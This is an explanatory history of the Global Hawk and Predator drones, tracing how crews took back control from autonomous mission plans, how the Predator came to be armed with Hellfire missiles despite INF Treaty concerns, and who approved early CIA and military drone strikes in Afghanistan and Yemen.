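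The 1999 accidents only partly support the 2005 roadmap's case for correcting the software after each crash. The lessons that Drezner and Leonard record were changes to human procedures, specifically to how the Air Force coordinated its frequencies and how the test team checked its mission plans.

### How combat brought the operators back in

One operator told Drezner and Leonard that the designers had expected people to use the Global Hawk like a "wind-up toy". That approach works for photographing a fixed target, such as a bridge or a barracks, but not for finding a missile launcher that moved that morning, when the plan may be weeks old.

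Air Force crews began to work around the aircraft's mission plan during the tests. The 31st Test and Evaluation Squadron, a unit of operational staff, joined the programme although this was not originally planned. The squadron learned to "trick" the aircraft into photographing targets outside its mission plan, and users soon valued this flexibility more than the number of pictures the aircraft could take in a flight. On exercises in Australia in 2001, crews found that they could also send the aircraft itself to an unplanned point, which Major David Hambleton, quoted by Grant, called "a big revolution in our thinking".

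The commands then disagreed about who should be allowed to make such changes. Joint Forces Command, which ran the demonstrations, wanted the Air Force to keep control of the aircraft but let units from different services take turns directing its sensors in flight. Air Combat Command, which would own the aircraft, wanted only Air Force units to control the aircraft or direct its sensors. Both commands assumed that people would choose the new targets.

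The war in Afghanistan made these improvised changes routine. Before the aircraft left, Northrop Grumman asked Raytheon, which made its sensors, for a quick way to redirect it. To meet a 90-day deadline, engineers adapted Raytheon's laboratory workstation for testing the sensors so that it could be used in the mission control element. The pilot had previously managed both the aircraft and its sensors, but now shared the work with a sensor operator. Some of the first sensor operators were Raytheon engineers. By the third combat mission, 80 to 90 percent of the targets were unplanned, according to Smithsonian magazine.

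On 18 November 2001, for example, prisoners rioted at Shebergan in northern Afghanistan while a Global Hawk was flying near Kandahar, a few hundred miles to the south. The crew redirected it, and its infrared camera showed where the fires were. Three weeks later, controllers abandoned another planned mission and sent the aircraft to the mountains of Tora Bora. At 2 a.m. it photographed campfires, lookouts and cave entrances, and sent the pictures to analysts. Minutes later its camera picked up the flashes of direct hits from an AC-130 gunship. Colonel Ed Walby, who commanded the Global Hawk detachment, told Grant that setting a new heading took only "a few keystrokes and mouse clicks".

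The Air Force eventually changed its description of the aircraft as well. Aviation Week's *USAF no longer viewing Global Hawk as an autonomous system, official says* cites a brigadier general who attributed the change to combat experience. The service had dropped its original concept of an autonomous platform and was operating the Global Hawk as a remotely piloted aircraft so that it could respond quickly to changes on the battlefield. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, later also called the larger RQ-4B "remotely piloted".

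This is hard to reconcile with Guidry's phrase, or with the 2005 roadmap, which still used the Global Hawk as its example of autonomous flight from take-off to landing. The descriptions conflict mainly because they refer to different tasks. Guidry and the roadmap described how the aircraft flew, while the brigadier general's reason concerned how quickly people could send it somewhere new. Combat had moved decisions about where to go and what to photograph from planners before take-off to crews during the flight, but computers still operated the controls. "Remotely piloted" therefore meant much looser human control for the Global Hawk than for the Predator.

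Even in an emergency, crews were supposed to leave the flying to the computer. One of Moulton's instructors used to joke that the first step was to take your hand off the mouse. Moulton found this hard, because the Air Force teaches its pilots to keep flying the aircraft whatever happens.

More human control also created new chances for human error. Moulton was once flying an aircraft near the border of a country it was not supposed to enter. He began a turn, got distracted by chat room messages, and did not notice that the aircraft was heading the wrong way. The new sensor operator beside him tapped him on the shoulder and asked whether they really wanted to go left. Moulton turned the aircraft back in time.

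### Why it carried no weapons

The clearest explanation for leaving the Global Hawk unarmed comes from Steve Enewold, a vice president at its manufacturer, Northrop Grumman, who ran the Navy version. He told reporters that arms-control treaties would count an armed Global Hawk as a cruise missile because of its very long range. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that this would complicate weapons counts in several categories, which neither the Air Force nor the Navy wanted. An armed Global Hawk would still have been a drone under the Pentagon's definition, because it was meant to return.

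Enewold also said that the Global Hawk's sensors were, for the moment, worth more than the time saved by letting it attack targets itself. This makes sense because its main advantage was the area it could watch, and other aircraft were already available to carry bombs.

Cole's brief trade note *Warplanes* (2002) gives a diplomatic reason, which is that friendly and neutral countries would let American reconnaissance aircraft cross their territory because they knew the aircraft were unarmed. The two explanations are compatible, but neither is an official Air Force statement, and Cole names no source. None of these reasons concerned whether a computer could be trusted to fire.

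Cole also mentions that the Hellfire missile worked poorly after exposure to the cold at high altitude, which was already a problem for the Predator. The Global Hawk flew more than twice as high, so the Air Force would probably have needed a different weapon for it.

### Finding targets in Iraq

The Air Force sent one Global Hawk to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the same aircraft that had run off the runway at Edwards. This time its mission crew stayed at Beale Air Force Base in California, and only the launch team went overseas. The Air Force had just tested this arrangement. The 452d Flight Test Squadron's *March 4, 2003* records a successful trial in which a station at Beale controlled a Global Hawk at Edwards over a ground network. The deployed aircraft reached the war zone four days later.

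The Global Hawk's pictures went to an Air National Guard intelligence squadron in Reno, Nevada, and to the air operations centre in the region. Analysts in Reno studied them and posted descriptions in a secure chat room. Staff at the operations centre then passed the targets to fighters already over Iraq, by data link or by voice from a command aircraft. Grant reports that this allowed precise attacks within a few hours of a picture, and Moulton says that on some missions the strike aircraft arrived in less than an hour.

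The Global Hawk also helped F-15E crews who were searching for Iraqi forces inside designated areas called kill boxes. Searching one through the fighter's targeting camera took a long time, so planners sent the Global Hawk over the area three hours before the attack. According to Moulton, an intelligence officer at first objected that it was illegal to pass on a target without a second source. The crews already had permission to search the area and were going in anyway, so the pictures would only tell them where to look. The officer changed his mind and helped set up a direct data link, and the first such mission took place about two days later.

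In late March, a sandstorm blocked the view of the aircraft's ordinary and infrared cameras, but its radar could still image the ground. A JSTARS, a crewed radar aircraft, had found Iraqi troops and equipment moving to reinforce the Republican Guard's Medina Division under cover of the storm. The Global Hawk took more detailed radar pictures, which analysts in Reno used to help the operations centre direct aircraft carrying satellite-guided bombs. The Medina Division ceased to be an effective force, according to Smithsonian magazine.

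The aircraft flew on 18 consecutive days and took 3,655 pictures during the war. Grant lists what they helped people to locate and identify:

| Target | Number |
|---|---|
| Tanks | More than 300 |
| Complete surface-to-air missile batteries | 13 |
| Individual missile launchers | More than 50 |
| Missile canisters | More than 300 |
| Missile transporters | More than 70 |

Smithsonian magazine makes a bigger claim, crediting the aircraft with intelligence that led to the destruction of more than 300 tanks, or 38 percent of Iraq's known armoured force. Grant's wording is safer, because a tank that was found may not have been destroyed, and several aircraft may have reported the same one.

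Accounts also differ on the best-known statistic. Smithsonian magazine says this single Global Hawk identified 55 percent of all time-sensitive targets, those that commanders had to attack quickly or lose. Moulton, who flew in the campaign, says it was involved in 55 percent of the time-critical targets in Iraq's air defences. His narrower version fits better with the long list of missile equipment in Grant's figures.

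## Arming, firing and guiding a missile from the Predator

The Predator, like the Global Hawk, began by finding targets for other aircraft to attack. Over Kosovo in the spring of 1999, controllers in Italy could see Serbian tanks on the Predator's video, but the pilots they sent to bomb them could not, so the controllers had to describe the terrain and buildings over the radio. Whittle (2011), in *Predator's Big Safari*, writes that the controllers found it almost impossible to guide a pilot to a target this way.

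On 14 April the Air Force told Big Safari, its office for modifying equipment quickly, to fit the Predator with a laser designator within three weeks. A laser designator shines a beam on a target so that a suitable weapon or sensor can detect the reflected light. Engineers replaced the Predator's camera turret with one that combined an infrared camera and a laser, which Raytheon made for Navy helicopters. In a trial over Nevada on 12 May, a Predator marked targets for F-15E fighters. Three of their four bombs hit, and the fourth malfunctioned.

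The laser was used in combat once before the war ended. On 2 June a Predator sensor operator followed a Serbian military vehicle until its crew hid it in a garage or barn. The operator chose the aim point and marked the building with the laser for an A-10 attack aircraft, whose pilot then bombed it.

Air Combat Command afterwards put the lasers into storage because they were not an official requirement. General John Jumper, who had led the American air forces in Europe during the war, was furious to discover this when he took over the command in 2000. On 1 May he announced that the Predator would get its laser back and that arming it was "the next logical step".

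In June an officer from the Air Force centre that bought its aircraft briefed him on three possible weapons. The Air Force was developing a 250-pound satellite-guided bomb and a small cruise missile called the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, but neither would be in production for years. The Army's Hellfire, an anti-tank missile weighing about 100 pounds, was available immediately, and the Navy already used it with the same Raytheon turret. Fitting it to the Predator would cost as little as $485,000, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*. In the briefing, the autonomous missile lost marks for its technical risk and late delivery date, and Whittle's account mentions no objection to its autonomy.

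Nobody knew whether an aircraft as light as the Predator would survive launching a missile. A spring on the standard launcher held the missile until it pushed forward with 600 pounds of thrust. That force might have torn off the Predator's wing, so the engineers had to reduce it to about 235 pounds. They also had to change the missile's software, because helicopters fired it from below 2,000 feet and the Predator normally flew at about 15,000 feet.

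In the first test, on 23 January 2001, the team chained a Predator to a concrete pad in California and fired an unarmed missile at a tank three miles away, hitting the turret. An Army laser on the ground, half a mile from the tank, marked the target. On 16 February a Predator launched a missile in flight for the first time, again using a laser on the ground. Five days later a Predator fired a live missile and guided it with its own laser. By the end of May the team had fired from as high as 15,000 feet. On 7 October a Predator fired its first missile in combat, in Afghanistan.

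That December Jumper, now head of the Air Force, approved a requirement to fit Hellfires to every Predator. The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Perspective* (2003) called the combination unprecedented, because an aircraft that could wait so long made it hard for an enemy to hide. However, the *UAS Roadmap 2005* reported that attacks took Predators away from the search for moving targets, partly because crews had to spend time getting permission to fire.

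### The treaty question

Meanwhile, a legal problem with the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had held up the project. The treaty, between the United States and the Soviet Union, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km. Its text (Reagan Library, 1987) defines a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relies on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. The ban covered those that took off from the ground and delivered weapons.

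Read literally, the treaty's definition of a cruise missile covers an armed Predator. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. The Pentagon's figures give the Predator a loitering speed of 70 knots and a loaded endurance of 14 hours. At that speed it would cover about 1,800 km, well within the range the treaty banned.

Another clause of the treaty counted all cruise missiles of a type as weapon-delivery vehicles once either side had flight-tested one of them for delivering weapons. On the strictest reading, a single test shot could have made the whole Predator fleet illegal, including aircraft that had only carried cameras.

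The National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), a collection of documents that Whittle obtained, records that the State Department's general counsel held that an armed Predator would violate the treaty. One Air Force officer warned in an e-mail that this would be a "serious setback" for plans to build unmanned combat aircraft. Jumper told the head of the Air Force that the opinion should not be allowed "to stand or to ripen".

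While the engineers waited, they could not attach a missile to a complete Predator, so they took the wings off one, rested them on sawhorses, and ran wires from a missile on one wing to the computer in the fuselage. The journalist Lopez reported that flight trials were due to start on 17 November 2000 but would probably be delayed unless the lawyers decided quickly. The trials were delayed, and by Whittle's count the project was stuck for nine and a half weeks.

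On 21 December Under Secretary of Defense Jacques Gansler cleared the tests. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Compliance Certification of Predator Tests and the DARPA/USAF X-45A* (2000), says that review groups had found the tests consistent with the INF Treaty and two other arms-control treaties. It certified only the test plans the groups had seen. A covering note added that other plans, such as basing unmanned combat aircraft in Europe, would need another review.

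The government has kept its legal reasoning secret. According to the National Security Archive, Whittle's later book credits the argument to Richard Clarke, a White House official who had worked at the State Department when the treaty was negotiated. Clarke argued that a cruise missile by definition has a warhead, whereas the Predator was a platform with landing gear that was meant to return. The treaty's definition never mentions a warhead. His point about returning has more support, because the treaty measures range "from the point of launch to the point of impact", which makes much more sense for a vehicle that ends its flight by crashing into something than for one that lands on a runway.

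Russia never accepted the distinction between armed drones and cruise missiles. In July 2014 its foreign ministry complained that American armed drones "clearly fall under" the definition of land-based cruise missiles, according to the Arms Control Association. Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* quotes the American reply that the treaty placed no restrictions on "two-way, reusable, armed UAVs". Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov told TASS in 2019 that the United States had refused to add a protocol separating drones from cruise missiles.

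By then the treaty had ended without the two governments settling the question. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, President Trump justified the American withdrawal by citing Russia's violation of the treaty and China's absence from it. Russia's violation involved a different weapon, the 9M729 cruise missile.

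Steve Enewold of Northrop Grumman expected an armed Global Hawk to count as a cruise missile, but the INF Treaty does not explain why. The aircraft could fly about 20,000 km (32 hours at 340 knots), far beyond the treaty's upper limit of 5,500 km. He must have had a different treaty in mind or been speaking loosely.

The treaty's definition would have covered self-flying and remotely piloted drones alike, and Clarke's argument would have exempted both.

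### One shot, step by step

The Predator's Hellfire missile homed on reflected laser light. A designator in the drone's camera turret sent out infrared pulses, which scattered off whatever they hit, and a sensor in the missile's nose detected the reflection. If the spot drifted left, the missile's fins steered it left until the spot was centred again. The missile had no stored picture of a tank or a truck and could not tell them apart.

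The table gives a simplified sequence for one shot.

| Step | Who or what did it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the target in view | The sensor operator pointed the camera, and the turret steadied it against the aircraft's movements | Shared |
| Arm the missile | The pilot sent a command, which software on the aircraft carried out | Human |
| Choose the aim point and switch on the laser | The sensor operator | Human |
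| Launch | The pilot | Human |
| Fly to the laser spot | The missile | Automatic |
| Hold or move the spot during the flight | The sensor operator, with the turret steadying the beam | Shared |
| Explode | The missile's fuse | Automatic |

Firing a missile and guiding it were separate jobs. In the first two tests, the Predator launched the missile while someone on the ground guided it, and over Kosovo the Predator's operator had marked a target for another aircraft's bomb. The crew of an armed Predator did both jobs. Thomas Cassidy, the president of General Atomics, told Whittle that the company had wanted a pilot involved from the start, so that either the pilot or the payload operator could fire any weapons. In practice, the pilot fired and the sensor operator kept the laser on the target, so a hit normally took two people.

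Until launch, the crew was in the loop, because the missile stayed on its rail unless the pilot acted. During the missile's flight, the crew was closer to being on the loop, because the missile flew to the laser spot without further instructions. The crew could not call the missile back, but the sensor operator could divert it to an empty field nearby by moving the laser there, provided the missile still had time to turn.

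How much control the crew had after launch depended on the type of missile. In late 2002, Iraqi fighter jets were trying to shoot down Predators, so Big Safari armed some of the drones with the Stinger, a small heat-seeking anti-aircraft missile. The crew didn't have to keep a laser on the Stinger's target, but they couldn't redirect the missile after launch.

For the ground tests, the team used electrically heated stovetop burners as targets. One of the four live missiles hit the ground between two burners. On 23 December 2002, a Predator fired a Stinger at an Iraqi MiG-25 that had already fired at it. The Stinger dived away and missed the jet by a wide margin, and the MiG's missile destroyed the drone. A crew member had to choose the target and fire with both the Stinger and the Hellfire, but the crew could change the aim point after launch only with the Hellfire.

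### Hitting a moving vehicle

Suppose a Predator at 15,000 feet fires at a car 20,000 feet away along the ground. The straight-line distance between them is 25,000 feet, or about 7.6 km. The Hellfire's top speed is supersonic, but the missile slows after its motor burns out, so 300 metres per second is a reasonable round figure for its average speed. At that speed, it takes about 25 seconds to arrive.

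At 50 km/h, the car covers nearly 14 metres every second.

| Interval | Time | Distance the car travels |
|---|---|---|
| Missile's flight | 25 seconds | About 350 m |
| Two-second delay on the satellite link | 2 seconds | About 28 m |
| Part of the delay due to the satellite's distance | 0.5 seconds | About 7 m |

The first figure depends on the missile's assumed speed. At an average of 400 metres per second, the missile would take 19 seconds and the car would travel about 265 metres. In either case, a weapon aimed at the car's position at launch would miss by hundreds of metres. Laser guidance avoids this by correcting the missile's course as the laser spot moves with the car.

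The link delay is a separate problem that a faster missile would not remove. The operator sees the car where it was a moment ago, and the correction takes another moment to reach the turret. If the operator keeps the crosshairs on the car in the picture, the laser spot will trail about 28 metres behind the actual car. The operator can aim ahead on a straight road, but this fails if the driver brakes or turns.

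An error of 28 metres would have made the early missiles useless against people. Before the war in Afghanistan, the CIA paid for an adobe building in California so the team could test the Hellfire against a house. The missile's charge was meant to pierce a tank's armour, so it went through the wall and buried itself in the ground. Whittle writes that the missile was unlikely to kill anyone unless it hit them directly or exploded very close to them. The team began asking the Army whether the missile could be modified to scatter fragments over a wider area.

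Turrets can avoid most of the satellite delay by using an automatic video tracker. The operator still chooses the car by marking it on the screen, but a computer on the aircraft then keeps the camera and laser on that part of the picture without waiting for the satellite. The tracker can lose the car under trees or drift onto another vehicle, and the operator will see the mistake late because of the delay.

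Even with a perfect tracker, the crew had to move the laser spot themselves if they decided to divert the missile, for example because a bus had pulled up beside the target car. They could not respond to anything that happened in the last two seconds of flight, which began with the missile still up to 600 metres away. If the crew's reaction and the missile's turn took another two or three seconds, the crew could respond only to events in roughly the first 20 seconds of a 25-second flight.

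### Replacing the master arm switch

An armed aircraft with a pilot on board has a master arm switch in the cockpit. While the switch is off, the trigger does nothing, so knocking it by accident does not launch a missile. The Predator had no cockpit, and its pilot might be on another continent.

The *UAS Roadmap 2005* lists this as one of two extra problems in certifying weapons for drones. The other was making sure that a drone's many radio transmissions did not interfere with its weapons. To replace the switch, engineers had to provide an independent way to remotely arm the weapons and make them safe again. The military's safety board for non-nuclear munitions was concerned about both functions.

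The pilot could arm a missile by sending a command. The Pentagon's planners considered it harder to return the arming switch to "off" after a launch or when the link failed. They did not explain why, but the difficulty is clearer when the link failed, because the pilot could not send the "off" command and the aircraft had to make its own weapons safe.

Engineers have to decide how long the aircraft should wait after losing its link before it disarms its missiles. If the software disarms them whenever the link drops for a fraction of a second, it may do so in the middle of an attack. If it waits too long, an aircraft with live missiles may be circling or heading for its base with nobody in control. There is also a risk after a successful launch, even with a working link, because a second missile may remain under the other wing. If the arming switch stays on, a stray firing command could launch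 that one too.

The Predator automatically makes its weapons safe if it loses its link. This automatic function is unusual for a weapon because it can only take away the ability to fire.

In 2005 the master arm function depended on manufacturers' proprietary software, which differed from one drone to the next. The Roadmap warned that adding more of these separate programs would greatly complicate weapons certification, and called for a single standard, mandatory for every armed drone. It also suggested that the Air Force's certification office might be requiring unnecessary tests for dangers to an aircrew, since drones had no crew on board.

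### Separating the weapons from the camera

The planners also worried that a command meant for something else might fire a weapon. They wanted drones to join a common military network in which one machine could direct another's sensors without human involvement. For example, a radar aircraft that detected a moving vehicle might automatically turn a drone's camera towards it. If the drone's camera and missiles accepted commands through the same software, a faulty message to the camera might launch a missile.

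The *UAS Roadmap 2005* therefore called for four separate sets of controls:

- flying the aircraft
- working the payload, such as cameras, radar and radio relays
- using weapons, including electronic ones
- keeping track of other aircraft and events nearby

A person or computer with access to the camera would not automatically have access to the missiles. The Roadmap required secure methods that would allow automated sensor tasking while "precluding inadvertent automatic weapons employment" through the flight or payload controls. The separation also meant that engineers could change a camera without recertifying the flight software.

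These were requirements for future systems, so they do not show how well the Predator of 2005 already separated the functions. The crash near Nogales the following year illustrated the general danger, although that Predator B was on a civilian patrol and the fault lay in a shared lever, not in a network. The lever controlled the camera on one console and the engine on the other, so when the pilot switched consoles, a position that had been a harmless camera setting stopped the engine.

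Software could not completely separate the Predator's camera from its weapon, because the laser that guided the missile was in the camera turret. A barrier between the two sets of controls could stop a camera command from launching a missile. But once a missile was in the air, a command that turned the camera would also turn the laser, and the missile would follow the laser spot. To keep the aim point under human control, engineers would also have had to block automated camera commands for the 25 seconds or so until the missile landed.

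## Who had to approve a Predator strike

A Predator's pilot launched the missile, but usually someone else had to approve the target first. That person might be an officer a few miles from the target, a general in Florida or an official at the CIA. On the first night of the Afghan war, several senior officers followed the same Predator mission, and more than ten years later one of them was still unsure who had given the order to fire.

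### The people between a sighting and a shot

The rules of engagement, the orders which set out when, against whom and on whose authority troops may use force, determined how far up the ranks a request had to go. Before the Afghan war, President George W. Bush and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command (CENTCOM), that they considered civilian deaths and damaged mosques a strategic problem because these could make the campaign look like a war on Muslims in general. *How We Missed Mullah Omar* (Whittle, 2014) reports that Franks then planned to decide for himself whether to bomb one particular building, even though he was running the whole war.

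The table shows the usual division of work in a military strike. Not every strike involved all of these people.

| Person | Job | Power to approve or stop a strike |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Flew the aircraft and launched the missile | Could hold fire, but normally needed clearance to shoot |
| Sensor operator | Kept the camera and laser on the target | Could warn the pilot, or move the laser after launch |
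| Intelligence analyst | Judged who or what was in the picture | Could not approve a shot, but could raise doubts that stopped one |
| Ground controller | Described the target to the crew and cleared the attack | Could refuse clearance or call off the attack |
| Ground commander | Decided whether his troops needed the strike | Could approve or refuse |
| Air operations centre | Assigned aircraft and handled targets away from friendly troops | Could approve within limits set from above |
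| Military lawyer | Advised on the law and the rules of engagement | Could only advise the commander |
| Senior commander | Kept the most sensitive decisions | Could approve, refuse or delegate |

Clearance gave the pilot permission to fire, but he could still hold back if he lost sight of the target or saw a child walk into view. American service members have to obey only lawful orders, so he could also refuse a plainly illegal one, such as an order to shoot people he knew to be civilians. In practice he rarely had the information to challenge an identification. If an analyst identified three figures on the screen as al-Qaeda fighters, the pilot could see the figures but not the phone intercepts or informants' reports the analyst had relied on.

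### Troops under fire

According to *Rise of the Robots?*, a study of drones in Afghanistan and Iraq by Doyle, a Royal Air Force officer, protecting soldiers in a firefight became one of the main jobs of air power in both wars. These strikes had the shortest chain of approval. The ground commander decided that his troops needed help, and a controller with them told the crew what to hit and cleared the attack. Nobody had to ask a general in another country, because the troops in danger were best placed to say where the enemy was.

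An incident in central Afghanistan in February 2010 shows how this could work, though procedures may have changed between the mid-2000s and then. A Predator was following two SUVs and a pickup truck before dawn, about three and a half miles from a dozen American special operations soldiers. The crew's mission intelligence coordinator watched the video in a room near the pilot's. According to Huffington Post's *Kill Chain*, the same video also went to an Air Force intelligence station in Florida.

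An AC-130 gunship was also overhead and running short of fuel. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, its commander and the ground controller both plainly wanted permission to attack. The controller told the crews that they had to positively identify the people in the vehicles before anyone could fire. The ground commander thought the convoy was still too far away to justify a strike and told everyone to wait, so the gunship went home without firing.

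The commander refused for a while, but helicopters later attacked the convoy. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error* reports that the Americans killed more than a dozen civilians, including two children. Several people had looked at the video and one had the power to refuse a strike, but this did not prevent the attack once they shared the same mistaken belief about who was in the vehicles.

### The attempt on Mullah Omar

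When the target was a named person, commanders could usually take longer to decide, because no friendly troops were waiting for help. The decision was also harder, because they had to know that they had found the right man, and he might be in a house full of other people.

On the night of 7 October 2001, the crew of an armed Predator was watching the home of Mullah Mohammed Omar, the Taliban leader, on the outskirts of Kandahar. The mission belonged to the CIA, but the two crew members, Captain Scott Swanson and Master Sergeant Jeff Guay, came from the Air Force. They worked on the grounds of CIA headquarters in Virginia. Franks followed the video from Florida and General Jumper, by then the head of the Air Force, from the Pentagon.

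American intelligence officials had traced Omar to the house. Planners decided against bombing it for fear of killing innocent people. When a convoy of three vehicles left, the commanders were sure he was in one of them. Major General David Deptula, a senior officer at the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, later put the probability at 98 percent (Woods, 2015, *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike*).

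The convoy stopped at a compound in the city shortly after 1:10 a.m., and some of the passengers went inside. Deptula wanted fighters to bomb the building. He thought the decision belonged to his superior, Lieutenant General Chuck Wald, who commanded the air campaign, and was amazed that Franks intended to make it himself.

Then a voice nobody recognised said "Cleared to fire" over a speakerphone in the operations centre. The clearance was for the Predator, but Wald assumed it was for the fighters and ordered the crew of a radar aircraft to stop them. The Predator's missile destroyed a vehicle outside the compound and killed several men, apparently bodyguards, but Omar escaped.

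Wald was in charge of the air war, but he had no direct line to the Predator's crew, so his order to stop went to the wrong aircraft. According to Whittle, he could not see the live video either. The CIA operation was so secret that staff had put the screen in the building next door, where French and Saudi officers would not notice it. But Deptula told Woods that he and Wald both watched the missile hit.

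Accounts also differ over who gave the order:

- Whittle wrote in 2011 that Franks ordered the strike.
- Woods writes that CENTCOM and the CIA had decided to use the Predator, and that, according to Franks's memoir, CENTCOM had the final say.
- Public Radio Tulsa (2016), drawing on Deptula's recollections, reports that the CIA took control and fired.
- The Intercept (2015) concludes that nobody is exactly sure.

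The order most likely came from Franks. Seymour Hersh, an investigative reporter, wrote in the New Yorker that same month that the CIA "did not have the authority to push the button", a line that CNN's *America Strikes Back* (2001) repeated on air. According to The Independent's summary of Hersh's account, Franks turned down a request to attack the building because of a legal obstacle, and the Predator's crew was ordered to hit the parked vehicles instead. This fits Whittle's account of a general who had kept the decision for himself. Deptula's account is weaker evidence on this point because he was in Saudi Arabia and admitted he had lost track of who was giving orders.

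Franks's reason for sparing the building is less clear. Hersh reported that Franks had received legal advice against the strike, and VOA News notes that Rumsfeld declined to respond directly when asked about Hersh's article. Whittle puts more weight on the risk to civilians. Both explanations could be true, since a military lawyer would have considered the likely civilian deaths. Either way, Franks could have rejected the lawyer's advice.

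Franks later complained that combat needs one line of authority, and that "in this goat rope" there had been four: CENTCOM, the Pentagon, the White House and the CIA. Deptula conceded that, in the rush to war, nobody had paid much attention to who was in charge of the drone.

### The CIA's own authority

Whittle records that on 4 September 2001, officials in Washington were still divided over whether the CIA could legally use an armed Predator. The attacks a week later ended the argument. Bush wrote in his memoir that he agreed when George Tenet, the CIA's director, asked for permission to kill or capture al-Qaeda operatives "without asking for my sign-off each time" (quoted in Woods, 2012, *How US Drone Assassinations all Began*).

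The New York Times reported in December 2002 that the CIA had a list of terrorist leaders it could kill. The Irish Times, relaying the story in *CIA has permission to kill terrorists*, reported that the White House had approved the list and that the CIA could act only if capture was impractical and it could keep civilian casualties low. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the list had about two dozen names. The president therefore made a general decision in advance, and CIA officials decided whether a particular strike met the conditions.

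The legal basis for this is partly secret. Woods writes that Bush lifted a 25-year-old ban on assassinations, but officials told the New York Times that he had not waived it. They reasoned that the ban did not apply because al-Qaeda's members were enemy combatants, whom a country at war may lawfully kill. According to The Intercept, Richard Armitage, Bush's deputy secretary of state, later described a secret 2002 presidential order that dealt explicitly with targeted killing by drone.

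CIA strikes also bypassed the military chain of command, at least on paper. At a February 2002 press conference, Rumsfeld said that CENTCOM controlled nearly everything the United States did in Afghanistan except the armed Predators, because the CIA had been operating them there first. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2002), a reporter then asked whether the CIA could "pull the trigger" without going to the military. Rumsfeld would not say, and added only that the Pentagon does not give other agencies their authority.

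On 12 October 2001, five days after the attempt on Omar, the CIA almost used a drone to attack a team of its own officers in Afghanistan, whom its analysts had apparently mistaken for al-Qaeda. Woods takes this from the memoirs of Gary Schroen, a former CIA officer.

### Zhawar Kili, February 2002

The press conference was about a CIA Predator strike on 4 February 2002 near Zhawar Kili, in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. The Predator fired a Hellfire missile at a group of men and killed three of them. Afghan villagers said the strike had gone wrong.

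The Predator's operators identified the men by their behavior, without knowing their names. Rumsfeld said the operators had watched a group of perhaps 10 to 20 people for some time, and that three had left it and moved among rocks and trees. A senior official told The Washington Times (2002) that the others had shown deference to one man in Arab dress, and that the group had been making "security arrangements". Some suspected that a tall man among them was Osama bin Laden.

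Four days after the strike, the Pentagon's spokeswoman told reporters officials did not know who had been killed because bad weather had kept troops from the site. *U.S. Following Up on Predator Strike; More Detainees Headed for GITMO* (Kozaryn, 2002) reported at the same time that the dead were said to be al-Qaeda leaders. Villagers said the dead were peasants collecting scrap metal. Dawn's *US missile killed peasant, says report* (2002), citing the Washington Post, named the tall man as Mir Ahmad.

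More than 50 American personnel eventually searched the area and found ammunition, an empty radio box, airline schedules, credit card applications and human remains. HeraldNet's *Pentagon defends missile strike* reports that Rear Admiral John Stufflebeem told reporters, "These were not innocents", but admitted that he did not know who they were.

The search did not justify that much confidence. Rumsfeld said that the operators went back to sites where they knew al-Qaeda had been, so soldiers could expect to find al-Qaeda's belongings there whoever the dead men were. Those belongings would also attract scrap collectors. The hours of video were better evidence, but people who are not terrorists also defer to older or taller men. The Pentagon's account does not give a name or occupation for any of the dead, while the villagers' account gives both for at least one of them.

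The public record does not show who approved the shot or make clear what part the military played. Rumsfeld said that "a decision was made to fire the Hellfire missile", but not who made it. A reporter pointed out that Stufflebeem had said there was no contact between the CIA and CENTCOM during the attack. General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that coordination had been close and almost continuous, and a Pentagon official told The Washington Times that the military had watched along with the CIA for hours. But neither Myers nor the official said that the military had the power to stop the strike.

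### Yemen, November 2002

On 3 November 2002 a CIA Predator destroyed a car in Yemen's Marib province and killed six men. The target was Qaed Salim Sinan al-Harithi, whom American officials accused of organising the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole in 2000. Airwars, a group that tracks harm from air strikes, calls it the first known American targeted killing by drone outside a conventional battlefield.

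The identification was much stronger than at Zhawar Kili. American and Yemeni intelligence officers had tracked Harithi's satellite phone for weeks, and the American ambassador had paid tribesmen for information about him. During the final drive, an analyst at the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, heard a six-second conversation on one of his phones and recognised his voice giving directions to the driver. An informant reported that the women in the group had got into a different car. "If the women hadn't gotten into another car, we wouldn't have fired," one official said.

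The Los Angeles Times (2003) reports that officials had already called off one CIA attack on him at the last minute because an analyst was not sure that they had the right man. On another occasion, according to a Yemeni official quoted in the New Yorker, the Americans were about to hit a truck carrying a heavy machine gun when a Yemeni agent, reached by phone, told them that the men were Bedouins.

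Bush did not approve the final shot. According to the New York Times report *Yemen Killing Based on Rules Set Out by Bush* (2002), he knew the CIA was pursuing Harithi, but his rules did not require his consent for each operation. Officials told the newspaper that "very senior officials" below the president had made the decision. Al Bawaba's *Reports* (2002) repeats the phrase without naming anyone. American sources also said Yemen's government had approved the strike.

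Lieutenant General Michael DeLong, the deputy commander of CENTCOM, later gave a more exact account. He was watching the video in Florida and talking to Tenet by phone. Tenet asked whether he was going to "make the call", and DeLong said he would. Tenet told him which SUV held the target, and DeLong replied, "Shoot him." Woods concludes from this that the military gave the final go-ahead for what is generally remembered as a CIA strike.

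DeLong was there, so his account deserves some weight, but it is one man's recollection and leaves the legal position unclear. If the CIA could kill people on its list without further approval, Tenet did not need to ask a general. Tenet may have been sharing responsibility, or the aircraft may have been under some joint arrangement that neither side has described. Or the rules may have changed since February, when Rumsfeld spoke as though the CIA decided for itself.

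The approval covered Harithi, but the missile also killed five others. One was Kamal Derwish, an American citizen suspected of recruiting for al-Qaeda in New York state. Officials first told CNN that the CIA had not known he was in the car. The Washington Post later reported that the CIA had known, and that he was never on its target list, according to emptywheel's *Revisiting the Al-Harithi/Derwish Assassination*. Dana Priest, a Post reporter, recalled an attitude that Harithi was so important that anyone with him was also a legitimate target. If so, the CIA could hunt only people on the approved list, but could also kill anyone who was with them.

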